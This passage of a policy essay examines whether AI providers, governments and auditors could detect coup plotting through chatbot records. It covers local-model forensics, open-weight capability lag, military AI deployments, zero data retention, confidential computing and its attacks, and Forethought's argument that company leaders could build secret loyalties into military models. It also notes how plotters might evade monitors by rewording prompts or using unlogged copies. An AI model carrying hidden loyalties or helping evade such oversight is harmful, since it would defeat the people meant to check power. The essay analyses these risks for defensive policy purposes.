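The hardware that runs a local model may belong to the user's employer. A colonel who plans a coup with the army's local model leaves the record with the army, whose administrators might read it. If a president plans a self-coup on the presidential office's server, the president's own staff control the evidence, just as the South Korean security service controlled the evidence on its secure phones.

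### What investigators can recover from the machine

*Comparative Analysis and Utilization of Digital Forensic Artifacts* compares the traces left by ChatGPT and Claude with those left by LM Studio and Jan, two programs for running models locally. Researchers at Dankook University in South Korea installed the Windows version of each program on a virtual machine and used it, then copied the disk and the program's working memory and captured the network traffic.

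| Trace | ChatGPT and Claude | LM Studio and Jan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Questions and answers, in cache files that the programs often clear | LM Studio kept both; Jan kept the questions but not the answers |
| Identity | Claude left an email address on the disk; ChatGPT supplied one through its data-export feature | LM Studio kept the email address of a signed-in user; Jan has no accounts |
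| Attached files | Names and contents in the cache | LM Studio kept a full copy; Jan had no upload feature |
| Network traffic | Throughout use | Only at start-up, update checks and model downloads |

The local programs generally left a more durable record of the conversation on the machine than the hosted services did, because they store it only there. Many of the files were still there after about two months, when the researchers stopped checking, so they might last much longer. The researchers also recovered deleted conversations from working memory, but most of that data disappears when the computer shuts down, so police would have to reach the machine while it was running.

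The researchers tested the method under favourable conditions, on two crimes they had staged themselves (an insurance fraud and a false article about a professor), so they knew what there was to find. They examined only four programs, all free versions on Windows, and no phones or web browsers. Their summary table lists answers among the data that local programs store, although they had found no answers in Jan's files.

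In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) ran ten scripted prompts through three local programs on Windows and Linux. He recovered every prompt and answer from LM Studio. From Ollama he recovered every prompt typed directly into the program, but no answers. From llama.cpp, which the other two programs use to run models, he recovered all, some or none of the prompts, depending on how the user had run it. LM Studio can also keep text extracted from a document after the user deletes the original, so a machine might still hold a draft decree that its author thought was gone.

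Murtuza assumed that police could copy the whole machine and that the suspect was neither a capable state nor skilled at destroying evidence. His recovery rates therefore don't apply to the plotters an intelligence service would worry about most.

Even a complete local record lacks the independent timestamps and the account, linked to a phone number or payment card, that a provider could supply. Server timestamps could have settled when Lee Kwang-woo asked about martial law. Without an account, investigators would have to show by other means who typed the prompts.

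The greater loss is early warning. A provider can at least look for signs of a plot while the user is still typing, but police rarely seize a computer before they have a suspect.

### Traces outside the model

A local model leaves some evidence with other people because someone has to download it. In the Dankook tests, Jan contacted the model-sharing site Hugging Face to download the model. Such a download is very weak evidence of a plot. Users had downloaded Jan itself more than four million times by 2025, and nearly all of them must have had innocent reasons.

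Buying hardware for a leading model is more conspicuous, because few private individuals need a server of that size. The seller, the bank and perhaps a customs office would have records. But the same purchase by a ministry or intelligence agency would look routine.

An agent that runs locally still has to contact other companies' computers to search the web, send email or post on social media. Those companies can notice the activity without seeing the prompts. OpenAI could find posts from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi on X, although the Chinese teams behind it mostly used local models. If a group shares a local model through LM Studio, the server logs include the network address of each device that connects, so police who seized the server might learn which other devices the group was using.

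Even if one conspirator runs a model locally, any of the others might talk to the police or paste the plan into ChatGPT. Suppose each of n members independently has a 10% chance of putting something revealing into a hosted service. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five people, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

The 10% figure is invented, and the formula assumes that members slip up independently, though a disciplined leader could lower the risk for everyone at once. But a coup needs many participants, so unlike a lone attacker's plot, its security depends on people much less careful than its organiser.

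### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight model's lag by finding the day a public hosted model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

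*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to what users would notice.

Rankings of Kimi K3.1 Pro vary similarly. It scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Agent Arena, which scores models by how well they do in real users' sessions, it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

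### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. A high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed parameters alone would fill 44 cards. A server with eight large data-centre chips could hold them, but costs several hundred thousand dollars. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, made the same point about the model's predecessor, which is equally large.

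Small models are far easier to run. A compressed model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one of those graphics cards. Epoch AI scores Alibaba's hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model of that size at 144.9, and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, at 144.7. The margins of error are several points, and compression reduces quality somewhat, but a good home computer can evidently now run a model close to the previous year's flagships. Murtuza says even smaller models run on machines with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory.

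The skill required varies just as widely. LM Studio lets users find, download and chat with a model through an ordinary graphical interface. Moonshot's commands for starting Kimi K3.1 Pro are a few lines long, but the user needs a suitable server and the skill to keep it running. Plotters might need to bring in an engineer, who would be one more person able to expose them.

Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot. At those prices, rewriting a 20,000-word plan would cost about 30 cents. Anyone who wants to use the best open-weight model therefore has a strong financial reason to send the plan to a company that can keep a copy.

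### Whether the lag matters to a plotter

Open models lag behind closed ones, but this probably matters very little for most drafting and translation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take over more and more repetitive work. The newsletter has also argued that open models are perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making harder tasks possible. An aide who wants an emergency decree doesn't need a model that can do those harder tasks. A model as good as the best of 2025 can write formal legal prose and translate a press statement. Small models may do worse in less common languages or on the constitutional law of a small country, so the lag could matter more to a plotter in Burundi than to one in the United States.

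A stronger model might improve a plan by spotting a weakness, such as a court that could quickly overturn the decree. But the hardest questions in a coup concern facts that no model has, such as which commanders will obey. Plotters can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. If the South Korean special counsel is right that Yoon began preparing more than a year ahead, a three-month lag would hardly have affected him.

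For the engineering, however, the Malian consultant used Claude to build a system that would run on local models, presumably because Claude was better at the job. This advantage may not last. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Anthropic disrupted its surveillance cases between January and July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A consultant starting now might build much the same platform on the agency's own server without Anthropic knowing.

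### Are only the careless still visible?

If careful plotters run models locally, providers might have records of only the careless ones. Some state operators are evidence against the simplest version of this claim. The Malian consultant and the Chinese police officer who edited status reports with ChatGPT both had local models but used hosted ones anyway.

Individual lapses were only part of the explanation. One user in a Chinese operation against religious groups told Claude they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for surveillance, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. Someone in the bureau had apparently decided that the convenience of a foreign service was worth the risk of exposure.

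These users had much less to lose than someone plotting against their own government. An officer in China whom Anthropic catches loses an account, while a colonel whose coup plan reaches his government may lose his life. We can therefore infer little about how the colonel would behave from state employees' carelessness about an American company.

Published cases can't show how many plotters the companies missed. Ecologists handle a similar problem in counting fish by comparing two separate catches. Suppose providers had exposed 40 plots, police and journalists had independently exposed 20, and 8 were on both lists. The providers would then have found 40% of the plots on the other list. If they found 40% of all plots, there would be 100 in total. The two lists together contain 52, so 48 would be on neither list.

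Those numbers are invented, and the method would probably underestimate the total here. It assumes that being on one list does not make a plot more likely to be on the other, but careless plotters tend to end up on both. It would still be better than counting the companies' reports. Investigators would have to record which AI tools the plotters had used each time a plot came to light, even when the plotters had never used a hosted service. Nobody appears to have published such a list.

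The ability to avoid providers also depends on money, which gives governments an advantage in surveillance. The ANSE could run its surveillance on its own premises, while an opposition group in Bamako would struggle to buy a comparable server. The gap nearly disappears for writing leaflets or decrees, because a small model on a laptop is good enough for either side to do this privately.

### Proposals to restrict or trace open weights

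Governments could forbid developers to release the weights of their most capable models. Supporters of such a ban point out that a provider can block a user, but nobody can recall weights from thousands of computers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", Krywko reports. OpenAI competes with those models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restrictions for now and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

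The case for banning open-weight models to prevent political plotting is weak. Models that can draft a decree are already on people's computers, and an American ban would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot. A ban might do more to slow systems like Lakana 360, which benefit from stronger models, but only if China joined it. Developers can't train a model to be bad at writing unlawful decrees without making it bad at writing lawful ones.

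A milder option is for developers to require users to accept a licence or confirm their identity before downloading the model. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit may respect the licence, but an intelligence service that ignores its own country's warrant rules will not. Anyone who has the file can also pass it to others who never agreed to the conditions.

Developers could also try to watermark the text. A watermarked model slightly favours certain words, and software can later detect the pattern. This might show that a leaflet came from Kimi, but not who wrote it. It also couldn't tie several posts to one user, the way OpenAI's records did with Rybar's tweets. Anyone with the weights can modify the model, so its developer can't guarantee that the watermark will survive.

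Checks on large computers are more practical because there are fewer of them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training very powerful models. Identity checks would help police find out who had rented a server. The reporting rule would not cover a customer who only ran a finished model, and neither rule would apply to a server in the ANSE's own building.

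Each of these measures would also affect people with good reasons to avoid a provider. The woman in Chengdu who wanted a leaflet calling for a strike could write it with a local model, and Moonshot would have nothing to report. A national register of everyone who had downloaded such a model would include her, along with millions of hobbyists and companies. A government could use that register to start looking for critics.

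## Government deployments and sealed services: hosted AI the provider cannot read

In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. By May 2026 the site had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The prompts go to a server, as they do with ChatGPT, but the company that made the model may not be able to read them.

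Military officers and senior officials are much better placed to seize power than most chatbot users. If the government runs the AI service they use, it may have the best record of what they ask.

### What the Pentagon records about its own staff

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Users need a common access card, the department's electronic ID, and must be on its unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio. The department should therefore be able to link a session to a named person with a rank and a post, information that OpenAI might have lacked about the South Korean guard.

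The site keeps chat histories, so the prompts are stored somewhere. Public descriptions do not make clear whether the histories are on the department's systems or the companies', how long they are kept, or whether Google, OpenAI or xAI can read them.

The U.S. Army (2025) has clearer rules. In guidance from August 2025, it told the owners of its AI systems to capture "all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content". The aim is to comply with laws on records, privacy and freedom of information, but the logs could also help someone investigate a plot.

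Military users also have little privacy. In the standard warning on its computers, the Defense Department tells users that it may monitor their activity to investigate misconduct, crime and espionage. The U.S. Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), for one of its own chatbots, makes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. That exception would probably not cover an officer who asked the chatbot itself whether an order was lawful.

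These records could be very useful against a group of colonels, because their superiors would want to stop them and could look up what they had asked. The records would be much less useful if the plot came from the top of the department. An inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, could investigate, but the president can dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Congress has committees and an audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). However, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could concentrate power, argues that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check this kind of use.

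### Could Anthropic see what the military did with Claude?

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies, in June 2025. The military used Claude through the data company Palantir, including in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima (2026).

Sources disagreed about what Anthropic could see. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* cites an unnamed source who said that Anthropic had "visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it complied with the company's rules. However, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites a senior official who said that Anthropic had asked whether the military used Claude in the raid. If that is true,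 it suggests that Anthropic could not read the prompts. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department.

In March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a court filing that the company could not access the prompts or other data that military users entered. Its staff also could not log in to a department system to change or disable Claude, and any update needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a copy of a Wired article. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company repeated in a later filing that it had no visibility once the Pentagon deployed its models.

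The filings are better evidence than the unnamed source, because a named executive made specific claims that the government could have contradicted. But Anthropic's interests had changed between February, when it wanted to show that it enforced its rules, and March, when it needed to show that it could not interfere with a war. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir told Anthropic in general terms how customers were using Claude.

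The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found in August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that its technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The parties argued mainly about sabotage, so neither had much reason to test the claim about reading prompts. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

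The dispute is discouraging for anyone hoping that providers will notice a plot inside a government. Anthropic's best defence was that it could neither see how its system was used nor intervene. Other companies that want military contracts now have a reason to build systems that they can't see into or intervene in either.

### OpenAI's checks inside classified systems

OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers that check their use. Engineers with security clearances help the department, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the department does not cross three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

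The list of red lines does not include an unlawful seizure of power. Some steps towards one, such as tracking opposition politicians, might cross a red line, but a request to plan troop movements around a parliament could look like ordinary military work. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", so OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether an order was lawful, possibly while the department's lawyers insisted that it was.

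OpenAI does not explain who stores the prompts, for how long, or whom its staff would tell. Its stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. A cleared engineer who took classified prompts to a newspaper could go to prison. Forethought therefore wants to reform whistleblower law so that people in national-security work can talk to Congress.

| Deployment | Who holds the prompts | Whether the model's maker can monitor use |
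|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Unclear; the site keeps chat histories | Not public |
| Claude in classified systems | Government systems on Amazon's cloud | No, according to Anthropic's filings |
| OpenAI's classified service | Not public | Yes, through classifiers and cleared staff, according to OpenAI |

### What zero data retention leaves behind

Government contracts often require zero data retention, according to Forethought, and many businesses ask for it too. The provider's server still has to hold a prompt in memory while the model processes it, but the provider promises not to store the text afterwards.

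A provider can still run classifiers during that short time. Software built on a hosted model typically resends the earlier messages with each new one, because the model does not retain them. If an aide asks for an emergency decree, objects to the wording and demands a stricter version, a classifier can therefore process the whole exchange. It can't compare the exchange with what the aide asked last week. An investigator with a warrant the next day will normally find nothing at the provider.

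There are exceptions for flagged content. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs from its coding tool, Claude Code, for up to two years if it flags a session for breaking its rules, even when the customer has zero data retention, according to the tool's documentation. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and can keep a suspected match for human review. These exceptions cover only what the companies' classifiers flag, so they might preserve an exchange about building a weapon but probably not the aide's request for a decree.

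The customer may also keep its own copy. A ministry whose software saves every conversation would have a complete record even if OpenAI had none. Under zero data retention, the plotters' own institution may therefore hold the only evidence.

### How a sealed service works

Zero data retention depends on the provider keeping its word. In a sealed service, the hardware and software are meant to stop the provider from reading prompts at all. The technique is called confidential computing. Apple introduced one of the most thoroughly documented examples, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself. When someone makes such a request, it goes through these steps:

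1. The phone gets encryption keys for a group of Apple's servers. Each key comes with a signed statement from the server's security hardware, including a digital fingerprint of the software that the server is running.
2. The phone looks for each fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't secretly change old ones. If a server's software is not listed, the phone won't send it the request.
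3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use token proves that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.
4. A server decrypts the request in memory, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the user's data. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the running server, which can export only certain kinds of log entry that Apple specified in advance.

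Outside researchers can download the published software and look for ways it might keep or leak a request. Apple offers them up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. If Apple secretly added code to copy prompts, the software's fingerprint would change and phones would not send requests to the server. Apple could add the new fingerprint to the log, but then researchers could find the code.

Users still have to trust Apple in some respects, because it designs the security hardware and writes the phone software that makes the comparison. An independent observer monitors part of how Apple checks its servers before using them, which helps, but ordinary users can't inspect the chips.

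A government could also pressure a company to stop offering a sealed AI service. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users in February 2025, after Britain reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Ending a sealed AI service would not recover requests that the servers had already deleted.

### What the operators can still see

Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp's AI features in 2025. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, also made Confer, a chatbot that uses confidential computing for whole conversations. The ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini described earlier are not sealed this way.

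The operators can still measure how busy their servers are, and a subscription service needs account and payment details. Those details might show that a general had become a customer, but not what he asked. If his phone or laptop stored the conversation, police who seized the device could read it.

Sealed hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server. Most hackers don't have that access, but the company that owns the data centre does, and the seal is supposed to keep that company out. The attack did not target Apple's chips.

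The size and timing of encrypted packets can also indicate what a chatbot is discussing, as Microsoft researchers showed in November 2025 in work they called Whisper Leak. They simulated an observer looking for one sensitive conversation among 10,000. For many of the models they tested, every conversation the method flagged was a correct match, although it found only 5% to 50% of the sensitive ones. They had trained it on a single topic, the legality of money laundering, and recognising an emergency decree among other legal documents would be much harder. Several providers have since added countermeasures.

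A provider could try to combine privacy with monitoring. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was developing protections to keep conversations private even from its own employees. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and could refer conversations involving threats to life, plans to harm others, or "societal-scale harm" to human reviewers. A bloodless coup might count as societal-scale harm, although OpenAI's example was a massive cyberattack.

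Such an exception would be hard to open to inspection. Users could check how it worked only if the company published the classifier, but plotters could then test different wordings until one went undetected. If the company kept the classifier secret, users would have to trust that the classifier did not also flag critics of the government.

### When the plotters run the AI company

Employees of AI companies also use their company's models, sometimes months before the public can and with fewer safeguards. Usually only the company has a record of what they ask. A reviewer who finds an outside user planning something dangerous can ban the account, but one who found the same thing in the chief executive's account would be investigating their own boss.

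*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could replace many of them. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024, but AI systems might obey whoever controls them. The leaders of an AI company could use its best models to plan a takeover, or could build secret loyalties into the models it sells to the military.

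The argument depends on how much of the work AI can take over. A chief executive today has no army, and a model that writes excellent plans can't make a general follow them. The danger would be much greater if armed forces relied on AI to operate weapons and run their command systems, because a company that had tampered with the models might then gain some control over those forces.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to log and monitor the use of their most powerful systems, including by senior staff, and to let outsiders check that the safeguards work. They also want companies to share information about how they use their computing power, which could expose a leader who secretly ran thousands of copies of a model, even if nobody outside the company read the prompts.

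Forethought's later policy ideas extend this to governments. Agencies would keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a special court or a congressional committee, and the GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. Forethought points out that AI is in principle easier to audit than human officials, because it creates records as it works.

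Such a search would be far more manageable than monitoring the public. Suppose 10 of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users were plotting, and software caught nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of the others. Reviewers would have about 139 cases to read, or roughly 23 hours of work at ten minutes each. But military staff often write about troops and emergencies, so the software might wrongly flag 1 in 100, producing about 13,000 false alarms. The number of plotters is invented, but an oversight body would probably need either very accurate software or a narrower group to watch.

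### What governments and companies have adopted

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to outside oversight of internal use. It requires the largest developers to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and it protects employees who report such risks. But the agency does not receive logs. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from specific dangers, such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A quiet plan by a company's leaders to gain political power would not clearly qualify.

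Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This rule could obstruct an executive who used the ordinary model, but it would do little against one who could order staff to train a version without it. It also doesn't give outsiders any usage records. No major AI company appears to have given an independent auditor continuing access to logs of how its leaders use its models.

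The Army's record-keeping rule covers part of what Forethought wants from government. It does not by itself send anything to Congress or a court.

### The case against keeping and sharing the logs

Military prompts can contain the time of a raid or the name of an informant, so an auditor would need a security clearance. The executive branch generally decides who gets one, and could therefore keep out an auditor it disliked. Forethought also acknowledges that some safeguards could slow the government's adoption of AI, and favours those that reduce capability only slightly.

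A large store of logs would be an obvious target for spies. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The theft of a central archive of officials' AI conversations could be worse, since the archive might include their current plans as well as their personal problems.

The most serious objection is that a leader planning a self-coup could use the archive first. He could search for officers who had asked whether they must obey an unlawful order, and replace them before giving one.

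Auditors could reduce these risks by leaving the logs where they are. Each day an agency or company could compute a digital fingerprint of its log and file only the fingerprint with a court. If someone later altered or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. Hackers who broke into the court's files would learn nothing about the conversations. The agency could also encrypt the logs so that opening them required one key from the agency and another from the court, which would stop a president from searching them alone.

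The fingerprint would protect only what the system had recorded. A chief executive or minister who used a separate copy of the model with logging turned off would leave no entry to check. To detect such use, auditors would have to compare the logs with the computing power the organisation had used, and drafting a few pages would use far too little to notice.
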